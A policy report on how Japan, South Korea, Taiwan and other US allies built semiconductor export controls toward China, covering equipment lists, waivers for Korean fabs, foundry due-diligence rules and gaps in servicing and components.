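When asked whether the measure was aimed at China, trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura replied that it applied to all regions and that Japan was not following the American rules, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by CISTEC, Japan's export control information centre. But Jiji Press reported in the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that METI had exports to China in mind.

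Exporters can use bulk licences, which cover many shipments, for 42 countries and regions. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Each export to the roughly 160 others, including China, needs an individual licence. This applies regardless of who owns the receiving plant, so a machine for a Samsung plant in China needs an individual licence even though the same machine for a Samsung plant in South Korea can be shipped under a bulk licence.

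Nishimura said the measure was not an embargo and that Japan might approve sales if it saw no risk of military use. Japan did not announce a presumption of denial, whereas BIS normally refuses applications for Chinese-owned advanced fabs.

### The list compared with the American one

The table gives METI's six groups, with examples from CISTEC.

| Step | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
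| Deposition | 11 | Cobalt plating, tungsten and ruthenium films, coatings for EUV masks |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that remove gaps inside thin films |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines, EUV coating and developing machines, EUV pellicles and the machines that make them |
| Etching | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional transistors and for narrow, deep holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks |

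The American tool list of October 2022, 3B090, had 11 types, all for deposition. The Japanese list coincidentally also has 11 deposition items. According to CISTEC, a single Japanese item covers at least 95 percent of 3B090, because METI put many kinds of metal-deposition machines into one entry. The other ten deposition items were not on 3B090.

Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, an electronics distributor's copy of the American list, makes it possible to compare individual entries with the Japanese text of 2023.

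| Equipment | American list, October 2022 | Japanese list, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cobalt electroplating | Listed | Listed |
| Vapour deposition of cobalt or tungsten from the bottom of a hole upwards | Listed if gaps in the metal are 3 nm or less | Same limit |
| Atomic layer deposition that fills openings with tungsten or cobalt | Listed for openings under 40 nm wide and over five times as deep, below 500°C | Same limits |
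| Deposition of the metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage | Listed if the machine uses certain aluminium and titanium compounds | Listed only with further conditions, including a chemical container designed for over 45°C |
| Immersion lithography | Not covered, because the formula uses a K of 0.35 | Covered, because the formula uses a K of 0.25 |
| EUV coating and developing machines | Not listed | Listed |
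| Etching machines for three-dimensional transistors | Not listed | Listed |

The matching limits make it unlikely that METI wrote its list independently, although Nishimura said Japan was not following the Americans. He was right, however, that the measures differed. Japan listed cleaning, etching and lithography machines that Washington had not, and required licences to export them to any country.

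Japan was also stricter than the Netherlands on lithography. Its 2023 entry covered immersion machines regardless of their overlay, the error in aligning one pattern with the next, while the Dutch order covered only those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. For several weeks in autumn 2023, Nikon needed a Japanese licence to sell a machine with a 2 nm overlay to an advanced Chinese fab. ASML could sell a comparable machine without a Dutch or American licence, unless the buyer was under separate American restrictions. This created a risk that ASML would backfill sales Nikon lost to the controls.

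### Where Japan stopped

The 23 items are machines, except for the EUV pellicles. METI also controlled the software to operate them and the technology to design or make them, but it did not add photoresist or other chemicals. Cutting off photoresist could have hurt Chinese fabs quickly, since they have to keep buying more.

The more important gap was in node-agnostic tools. The American end-use control covered even ordinary etching machines bound for a Chinese fab making 14 nm chips. Tokyo Electron could sell the same fab a similar machine without a licence if it fell outside METI's specifications, unless Japan's general controls on weapons uses applied. A commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that no ally had imposed a comparable end-use control on chipmaking. Japan had therefore stopped its companies from replacing American sales of the specialised machines it listed, but not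 of the general-purpose machines they were best placed to supply.

The effect of the controls also depended heavily on how METI decided license applications. In *Photolithography and thin film deposition equipment export to China*, Chen expected Tokyo to focus on lithography and deposition tools for advanced processes, even though the list was broader.

### The 2024 revision

In October 2023, BIS added more types of equipment to its own list, including etching and cleaning machines. It also extended the entry for cobalt electroplating to cover "electroless" plating, which deposits the metal through a chemical reaction instead of an electric current, after a commenter pointed out the omission. Japan's entry had the same omission, which METI did not correct until 8 September 2024.

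METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) says the aim of revising the equipment entries was a "level playing field". METI made some entries stricter, including the one for machines that deposit the switching-voltage metal, where it lowered the container temperature from 45°C to 30°C a day after the Dutch made the same change. It relaxed the lithography rule by exempting immersion machines with an overlay above 2.4 nm. This matched the American limit and the new Dutch one, and removed a restriction on Nikon that ASML had never faced.

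METI also added quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, microscopes for copying chip designs, and technology for making "gate-all-around" transistors, the design used in the most advanced logic chips. Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Implements Export Controls on Advanced Technology* (2024) lists all four among the new American controls of September 2024. Japan had published its plans on 8 July, this time before the United States.

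### The 2025 additions and after

METI published its next proposal the month after the United States issued another large rule. CSIS translated the proposal as *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The final version of the controls took effect on 28 May 2025.

According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), it added:

- etching machines for the vertical connections that join stacked chips, such as high-bandwidth memory
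- five more kinds of deposition machine, and new cleaning and annealing machines
- inspection machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
- upgrades for immersion machines, with a 1 percent test for increased output
- nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern instead of printing it with light, if their overlay is 4 nm or less
- software for designing chips that need multiple patterning.

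The Dutch list of April 2025 has the same limits for defects, overlay measurement and increased output. The nanoimprint entry matters for Canon, which began selling a nanoimprint machine in 2023 as a cheaper alternative to EUV.

METI also adjusted older entries. One kind of etching machine had counted as advanced if, among other things, it could switch gases in under 300 milliseconds and control the temperature of at least 20 zones separately. The new limits were 500 milliseconds and 10 zones, so slower and simpler machines now needed licences. But METI relaxed an entry for equipment that deposits carbon films, raising the minimum film thickness from 100 nm to 2,000 nm.

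Japan also controlled AI chips for the first time, but less strictly than the United States. A chip needs a licence if it scores at least 6,000 on the American measure of speed multiplied by bit length and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the 2022 American limit but falls below the Japanese one. Japan also kept the data-rate test, which Nvidia had sidestepped and BIS had dropped in 2023. These looser chip rules matter less than a gap in the equipment rules would, because Japan is not a major source of AI chips.

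Japan has continued to change its controls, according to *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for exporters. Since 9 October 2025, companies have had to check the buyer and intended use of many ordinary chips and inspection machines, including those going to China. Since 14 February 2026, Japan has also required licences for certain equipment that contains reprogrammable chips. Exporters could previously avoid the control on such chips by building them into a larger product. METI opened another package of changes for comment on 19 October 2026, but had not enacted it by early November.

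### Chinese pressure

China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, raised the controls with his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, in Beijing days after Japan announced them. According to the Chinese summary that CSIS quotes, Qin recalled that the United States had once "brutally contained" Japan's own chip industry and said Japan "should not help a villain do evil". When METI published the final ordinance in May, China's commerce ministry said the ordinance would seriously damage companies in both countries, Chinascope reported.

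On 3 July 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, would require licenses from 1 August. A report carried by Nordot described this as apparent retaliation for the American restrictions. Japanese manufacturers also needed the metals, so the announcement served as a warning to Tokyo too, whether or not China intended it as one.

The most serious reported threat came in 2024. That September, Bloomberg reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals needed to make cars. Toyota had reason to worry, since China refined 85 percent of the world's rare earths in 2021, according to CSIS, and had used them for political leverage before. A shortage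 could have cost Japan far more than the lost equipment sales. Bloomberg also reported that American officials were working with Tokyo on mineral supplies.

The September 2024 revision took effect within days of the report, but METI had published it in July, so it is weak evidence of how Tokyo weighed the threat. The January 2025 proposal is better evidence. Japan still proposed controls on a long list of additional equipment, but again defined the equipment by technical specification, applied the controls to every destination and did not name China. It did not propose a ban on servicing, one of the two things China had reportedly warned against. The threat may have contributed to that omission, though Japan also had commercial reasons for not restricting servicing.

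### Tokyo Electron's sales in China

Tokyo Electron's revenue from China rose after the 2023 controls, which suggests that they did not hurt Japanese sales badly. According to the company's published results, China accounted for about a quarter of its sales in the year to March 2023, the last before the controls, and about 44 percent the following year. The share was about 39 percent in April to June 2023, just before the rule took effect, and almost 50 percent in the same quarter of 2024.

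Part of the increase in China's share came from falling sales elsewhere. Total sales fell from ¥2.21 trillion to ¥1.83 trillion between the two financial years, which implies that sales outside China fell by almost 40 percent. China's share would have risen to about 35 percent even if sales there had stayed flat, but they grew by roughly half, from about ¥0.55 trillion to ¥0.81 trillion.

Stockpiling is a likely reason. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that Chinese fabs bought foreign machines early because they expected tighter rules. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS also concludes that export controls shifted Chinese demand towards less sophisticated machines without changing the overall trend in demand.

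This fits the design of the Japanese rule, which left most general-purpose tools unrestricted. The controls probably changed what Tokyo Electron sold to China more than how much it sold, though company-wide revenue cannot prove this. Tokyo Electron might have sold more without the controls, and some of the growth could have come from orders that American firms had to refuse. But those orders cannot explain all of the growth, because CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales also grew faster in China than elsewhere.

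## South Korea and Taiwan: factories in China, memory and contract chipmaking

The United States needed less from South Korea and Taiwan than from the Netherlands and Japan. The foreign direct product rule already let it restrict what Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC sold to China, but it needed new Dutch and Japanese rules to stop sales of foreign-made machines.

All three companies also own factories in China. From October 2022, the factories that made advanced chips needed American permission to bring in American machines. This gave Washington a second source of leverage over the companies, but using it fully would have hurt two friendly economies and disrupted the world's supply of memory. The United States therefore set strict rules on what the companies could sell to China but granted waivers for what they could bring into their own factories there.

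### Korean memory plants in China

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, where it agreed to buy a factory from Intel for $9 billion in 2020. Industry estimates in 2023 commonly put Xi'an at about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND output, Wuxi at about 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM and Dalian at about 20 percent of its NAND. China was also South Korea's main market for chips. According to CSIS, customers in China took roughly 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, though they included companies such as Apple that assemble their products there.

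The American limits of 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND threatened the future of these plants because memory chips sell only if they are advanced, as Wonho Yeon explains in the South Korean essay of *The Post-October 7 World* (Allen, Yeon and colleagues, 2023), a CSIS collection on how allies saw the October rules. Older logic chips, by contrast, still find buyers because they do different jobs from new ones.

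The reason is mostly cost. If one plant stays at 128 layers while a competitor moves to 256, the competitor gets about twice as many bits from each wafer. Even if each wafer costs 40 percent more to process, the competitor's cost per bit is about 70 percent of the older plant's (1.4 ÷ 2). The older plant can keep running for a while, but it will be hard to run profitably whenever memory prices fall. Permission to maintain a memory plant without upgrading it may therefore only delay its closure.

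Yeon writes that from November 2021 SK Hynix could not bring an EUV machine to its DRAM factory in China. *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls and their Implications to Korea*, a 2023 policy paper, says the lack of EUV tools limits how well such plants can make newer generations of DRAM. It urges South Korea to develop substitutes for the tools.

### From waivers to yearly licences

In October 2022 BIS allowed Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to keep using American equipment and technicians in their Chinese factories for one year. This prevented an immediate disruption, but the companies had only a year's permission when planning factories that run for decades.

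South Korean companies briefly hoped that Washington would relax the limits. In February 2023 the US government published the terms for its new chip factory subsidies, which defined leading-edge memory as NAND above 200 layers and DRAM at 13 nm or less. Three weeks later it proposed limits on what subsidised companies could build in China, using the earlier thresholds of 128 layers and 18 nm. These limits mattered particularly to Samsung, which, as Triolo (2024) notes, was seeking American subsidies while American controls restricted its business in China.

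The companies got a longer reprieve in October 2023, when BIS made the Samsung and SK Hynix plants "validated end-users". Under this programme BIS vets a foreign buyer once, and suppliers can then ship approved items to its approved sites without a separate licence for each sale. The status has no expiry date, but BIS can withdraw it. TSMC later received it too. Shortly before the October 2023 decision, Yeon wrote that South Korea favoured this solution because it used an existing regulation and would attract little attention, though many experts doubted that it could override the October 2022 rules.

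The status lasted about two years. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would end the status for foreign chipmakers in China, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported that both companies then received annual licences for 2026. According to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story, the new licences cover only certain equipment and technology and limit the quantities.

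| Period | Permission for American tools at the Korean plants | Main drawback for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year authorisation | No assurance of renewal |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | Validated end-user status | BIS could withdraw it, and did |
| 2026 | Annual licences | Quantity limits, and a policy against upgrades and expansion |
| 2027 | Under negotiation in November 2026 | Unknown |

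In the worst case Yeon described in 2023, the plants would have to leave China within three to five years, when they needed new equipment. By 2026, demand from AI data centres had made even older kinds of memory profitable again, and SK Hynix was trying to expand in Dalian.

Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. To raise part of the money, it wants to install American machines in empty factory space in Dalian and make more advanced NAND there. AsiaOne reported that Solidigm executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. In late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, repeated that the United States did not want to send more tools to China for upgrades or expansion. But the department had not formally refused the licence. The Treasury, which would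 have to waive separate restrictions on investment in China, was waiting for Commerce to act.

The Commerce Department was thus leaving SK Hynix's application undecided, much as the Dutch government had done with ASML's application for its EUV machine. Unlike ASML, SK Hynix had something to offer in return, which may explain why officials kept talking. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also said Washington was "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost", and urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

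### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 BIS restricted one of South Korea's most valuable products, high-bandwidth memory.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory because they can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. To produce each piece of text with a typical language model, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each requires reading 70 gigabytes. Ordinary server memory running at 400 gigabytes per second would take 175 milliseconds, while five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, at about 820 gigabytes per second each, would take 17 milliseconds. Real systems answer several users at once, so each read serves all of them. Manufacturers reach such speeds by stacking DRAM chips, joining them with vertical connections and placing the stack beside the processor.

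BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set the limit using "memory bandwidth density":

data rate ÷ area of the stack > 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

A stack of HBM3, a memory generation introduced in 2022, moves about 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres. That is about 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, far above the limit. Because the limit applies to data rate per unit of area, a supplier cannot avoid the control by selling smaller stacks with proportionally lower data rates.

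The control covered Korean firms through the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, because SK Hynix and Samsung make their memory with American tools. They need an American licence to ship controlled memory stacks from South Korea to China, but not to supply Nvidia's manufacturers in Taiwan. CSIS says Washington applied the rule to South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment because it judged that South Korea lacked "equivalent controls".

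BIS also made it harder for China to produce a substitute. Chinese memory makers need DRAM chips to build their own stacks, and BIS restricts the tools for making advanced DRAM. The December rule changed the definition of advanced DRAM to use physical measures, including a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

### What South Korea controls, and what it wants

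South Korea had the weakest domestic chip controls of the main allies. Its Foreign Trade Act let the trade ministry require licences for goods on lists agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar bodies. Its list of forbidden buyers followed United Nations sanctions, and its end-use controls covered weapons of mass destruction.

An August 2024 amendment extended the ministry's power to goods covered by "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include an informal arrangement like the one between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. But when CSIS reviewed the law in March 2025, the government had not yet used the new power for advanced chip technology. CSIS attributes South Korea's general reluctance to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation.

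South Korea restricts transfers of know-how more tightly than exports of goods. Companies need the ministry's approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies", and the ministry can review foreign investment in firms that hold them. South Korea has strong commercial reasons for these rules. In September 2024, police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of trying to steal trade secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker.

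American controls also help South Korea by slowing its competitors. Yeon reports that some analysts thought China would already have overtaken South Korea in NAND without the controls. But he says South Koreans worry more than Americans about losing the Chinese market, because memory makers need its revenue to pay for research. If China responds to the controls by replacing foreign memory with its own, Samsung and SK Hynix could lose the sales and the technological lead those sales fund.

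*The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, a 2024 study, finds substantial negative effects on South Korea's chip industry and a fall in export prices, especially for memory. A worldwide memory glut in 2022 and 2023 also pushed prices down, which makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate.

South Korea's chipmaking equipment industry complicates its position further. Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reported that the government's trade security institute expected tighter Japanese and Dutch controls to do South Korea little harm and perhaps offer opportunities. If those opportunities include selling tools that Japanese firms no longer can, South Korean firms would be backfilling. The 2023 policy paper acknowledges that Korean toolmakers would lose sales in China if the country joined a multilateral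 control regime, but argues that joining would give South Korea more information and more say in the rules.

Having a say mattered because Washington had negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan without South Korea, even though Dutch and Japanese controls also affected the Korean plants in China. Yeon said this left his country "in the dark" and "should never happen again". He wanted Washington to consult South Korea early and quietly. If the real aim was to get Korean factories out of China, he wanted the two governments to plan a gradual exit together, including help for the companies if China retaliated.

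### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's government publicly supported the October 2022 rules sooner than South Korea's did, though it gave up little by promising to help enforce them. Taiwan also had a more obvious security interest than South Korea in keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military.

Taiwan restricted its chip industry's dealings with China long before the United States did. Since 2002, government guidelines have limited what Taiwanese companies may invest in Chinese foundries, chip design and packaging. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing that makes chips down to 16 nm, just within the range covered by American controls, but it keeps its most advanced production in Taiwan. Waivers for Chinese factories therefore mattered less to TSMC than to the South Korean memory makers.

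In 2022 Taiwan also tightened its rules on trade secrets and travel. It added the technology for making chips at 14 nm and below to a list of national core technologies, and required many people who work with technologies on the list to get approval before travelling to China.

Taiwan's controls on goods are less strict. Although it is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, Taiwan copies the EU's dual-use list. CSIS says Taiwan treats China as a "restricted region" only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. Taiwan has no service controls like the US persons rule.

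Chinese companies can exploit this without moving anyone to China. In 2024 DSET, a research institute funded by the Taiwanese government, found that the Chinese company Bitmain had hired Taiwanese engineers to work remotely. Bitmain used their expertise, TSMC's factories and packaging by the Taiwanese company ASE to develop AI chips that came under export controls.

Taiwan's leaders see the chip industry as part of the island's defence. In 2021, then-president Tsai Ing-wen called it a "silicon shield", meaning that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips might deter an attack. This gives Taiwan reason both to cooperate with Washington and to resist policies that weaken TSMC or move too much of its production abroad. In the CSIS collection's Taiwanese essay, Chau-Chyun Chang argues that geopolitics should not distract Taiwan from mastering advanced technology.

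### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found dies made by TSMC. A die is a single piece cut from a finished wafer, which a packager mounts with others to make a usable chip. American rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020.

CSIS cites a report by The Wire China that TSMC had been making chips for Xiamen Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them on to Huawei. An unlisted Chinese company could legally order chips from TSMC if the chips fell below the American performance limits and were not for Huawei. TSMC therefore had to rely heavily on what its customer said about the design and the final buyer. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC's relationship with Huawei.

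CSIS also cites a Huawei laptop with a 5 nm TSMC chip as evidence that TSMC complied imperfectly. This evidence is much weaker, because the chip could have come from the stockpile Huawei apparently built up in 2020.

### The duty on foundries

BIS responded with a rule that put more of the burden on foundries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had trouble detecting such orders. A contract may forbid a foundry from analysing the customer's design, and even a foundry that has the design may struggle to work out the chip's performance. The customer may also send the dies to another company for packaging.

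Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product that combined high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. But it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packager combine them into a more powerful product.

The new rule, which companies had to follow from 31 January 2025, reversed the starting point. It presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip, so the foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. A foundry can avoid this in three ways:

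- An approved or "authorised" company designed the chip. BIS approved 33 designers at first, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others based in Taiwan or a listed friendly country could count as authorised if they had no Chinese parent and gave the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.
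- An approved packaging or testing company confirms the same thing.

BIS chose these tests because a foundry knows which process it used and can check the transistor count with the packager, so it no longer has to rely on the customer's claims about performance. Under this rule, TSMC would need a licence to send unpackaged advanced dies to a Chinese designer like Sophgo.

The first list of approved designers included no South Korean company, but the 24 approved packagers included Samsung, five other South Korean firms, TSMC and several other Taiwanese companies. From 13 April 2026, BIS made authorised status temporary. Designers had to apply for full approval, and lost authorised status 180 days after applying if they had not received that approval.

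In November 2026 BIS stopped letting foundries rely on a transistor count for smaller chips if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, certain other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the change to 19 November.

Suppose a Singaporean company designs a 12 nm chip with 10 billion transistors, Samsung makes it, and an approved packager confirms the transistor count. Samsung could have shipped the chip without a licence in October 2026, but now needs one unless BIS has approved the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Taiwanese designers can still qualify as authorised but Israeli ones cannot.

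The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit. But smaller designers had relied on the transistor count. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers will lose business.

### Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC

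In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to sell them controlled goods. The decision probably changed little for TSMC, which American law already barred from supplying Huawei. It mattered more for smaller Taiwanese suppliers of equipment and materials, because some of their products may contain too little American technology to fall under American rules.

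Taiwan also went further than other allies had by openly listing China's two most important chip companies as restricted buyers. The Dutch and Japanese governments had avoided naming them, even when writing controls with those companies in mind. According to CSIS, neither the Netherlands nor Germany had a list of restricted buyers, while Japan's was for companies suspected of involvement with weapons of mass destruction. But Taiwan's listing does not restrict what companies elsewhere make with Taiwanese technology.

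## What the allied rules left open: servicing, parts and named buyers

Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, testified to a US Senate committee in February 2023, before the Netherlands or Japan had published its controls. He said the two allies would not restrict their citizens' work in advanced Chinese fabs, ban sales to named buyers, or stop their companies from supplying China's own toolmakers. CSIS quoted this testimony in its March 2025 comparison of export control laws as a summary of how the allied rules fell short.

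The American rules also had gaps. Chinese firms that BIS had not listed could buy general-purpose machines, and listed firms could buy them through affiliates.

### Repairs, spare parts and software

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate chipmaking machines, replace parts and carry out preventive maintenance. A control on new sales does not affect machines already in China, which may depend on their suppliers for years.

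Suppose an advanced Chinese fab bought five etching machines from Lam Research and five from Tokyo Electron before October 2022. Lam now needs an American licence to repair its machines, and BIS will normally refuse one. Tokyo Electron can send a Japanese engineer without a licence, so it earns money from the repairs and the fab has a good reason to buy from it again. ASML also benefits, as more than 300 of its DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

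Spare parts and software are more tightly controlled than servicing labour. The Dutch order of 2023 covers specially designed parts and software for the machines on its list, so ASML needs Dutch permission to send them to China. CSIS cites a report from August 2024 that the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's licence for servicing and spare parts in China. If that report is correct, the refusal was evidently only partial, since ChinaTalk later wrote that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines they could no longer sell.

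American law also covers some of this work. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied for several American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of these licences when the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed the data. The Committee treats the applications as a sign of how hard ASML was working to maintain these fabs, but they also show that ASML asked for permission where it needed to.

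Some experts mentioned by ChinaTalk think a full servicing ban would make the machines inoperable within a year, while IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself is more sceptical, because most of the engineers who do this work are Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and Chinese fabs could employ them directly if ASML and Tokyo Electron left.

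Parts would be harder to replace. An immersion DUV machine gets its light from an excimer laser that eventually wears out, and the replacement usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might offer a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many other parts. A ban on labour alone would therefore probably achieve little, but one on the few parts hardest to copy could achieve much more if Japan joined.

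The most direct way to close the gap is for the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own version of the US persons rule. The Select Committee also suggests a way for the United States to act alone. American rules already forbid anyone to service illegally exported goods, so BIS could announce that advanced Chinese fabs probably contain such goods. Foreign engineers would then need an American licence to work on them. The Committee would still allow some servicing of lithography machines where this protects the integrity of the controlled equipment.

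### Components for Chinese toolmakers

Since October 2022, American firms have needed a licence to supply parts for chipmaking equipment that a company is developing or building in China. The allies have no equivalent rule, so a Chinese toolmaker can buy pumps, valves and lasers from allied countries, build an etching machine with them, and sell it to a fab that can't get a foreign one. According to the Select Committee, toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from outside suppliers.

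The component suppliers gain a customer from this, but that customer competes with the established toolmakers. One such competitor is SiCarrier, a state-owned company with close ties to Huawei. Its subsidiaries work on most kinds of chipmaking equipment, and in 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype DUV lithography machine from one of them.

China needs foreign components most in lithography, and some of the best come from Germany. Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, and Trumpf supplies the lasers for EUV, as Clubic's *Chips Act* notes. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a finished machine to China, but only Germany can license a direct shipment of lenses or lasers from a German factory.

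In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior American officials had asked Germany to stop shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, and that the German government was reluctant. CSIS, which cites the report, does not say who in China was buying them. It seems unlikely that Chinese toolmakers were getting Zeiss's best optics, because the Select Committee says the lack of comparable ones has pushed them towards less efficient designs. Tagesschau's *Wo Europa mit Hightech punkten kann* said in May 2024 that China could not receive machines with Zeiss's newest EUV optics.

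Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict exports to protect essential security interests. In July 2024 Germany added several kinds of chipmaking equipment to its national control list, including machines for inspecting wafers and for dry etching. German officials told CSIS that the aim was to align with the American controls, but they said that export controls should in principle apply to every country and that restrictions on a single country belong in sanctions.

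German governments had long hoped that trade would liberalise authoritarian states, a policy known as *Wandel durch Handel*, or "change through trade". Russia's invasion of Ukraine badly damaged that hope, and Germany's 2023 strategy on China promised to review its control lists. But German companies remain exposed to Chinese retaliation. In July 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Sindlhauser, a small German coatings company in ASML's supply chain. The ban was apparently a response to European sanctions over Russia, not to chip controls. Sindlhauser depends almost entirely on China for rare earths and other minerals, and by October it was at risk of closing within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*.

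Zeiss opposes wider controls. Frank Rohmund, the head of its chip division, says that restrictions accelerate innovation in China (Kyriasoglou and Engle, *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*). Zeiss has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right for older DUV machines, which Chinese companies are already learning to build. It is less persuasive for EUV, where Rohmund himself thinks China needs about 15 more years.

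Governments could close the gap by listing particular components or by requiring a licence for any part that will go into a Chinese chipmaking machine. A list is easier for exporters to follow, but many parts also have ordinary industrial uses, and Chinese toolmakers can redesign their machines around the listed ones. The Select Committee wants BIS to update such a list every year with advice from industry. The broader requirement would be harder to avoid, but it is a type of end-use control that the allies have so far used mainly for weapons.

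### General-purpose machines for unlisted buyers

American country-wide controls cover a few dozen types of tool that fabs use only for advanced chips. A Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can usually buy an American machine that works for both older and advanced chips, without a licence, if it is for a 28 nm line. The company might later use the machine to make 7 nm chips, or pass it to a fab that could not have bought it. Either could break American law, but BIS could act only if it found out.

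American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers all profit from these sales, but the Dutch and Japanese companies have an advantage because they can often sell the same kinds of machine to the listed fab as well.

ASML's sales show how buyers adapt when a rule covers only some machines or some fabs. The Select Committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i, an older immersion model, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the two newest models fell to zero. From November 2023, the American rule restricted the 1980i only for advanced fabs, and Chinese companies said they were buying it to make older chips. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

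The Committee still describes the 1980i as restricted only for certain Chinese companies, but the Dutch licence requirement of September 2024 applies to every Chinese buyer. The remaining gap for this machine depends on how readily the Dutch government grants licences.

For everything else, the Committee proposes a country-wide control on any machine that can process 300 mm wafers, the largest silicon discs in use. Engineers could not design around this limit, since every advanced fab uses wafers of that size. But so do many fabs making chips at around 90 nm and below, including ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The Committee acknowledges the risk to global supply and suggests letting companies keep servicing existing lines for older chips. A more modest step would be to extend two existing BIS lists, which cover node-agnostic tools for particular fabs, to all of China.

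### New names for listed firms

An Entity listing traditionally covered only the organisation it named. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying unless BIS listed it too. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed firms, but it has since suspended the rule until January 2027.

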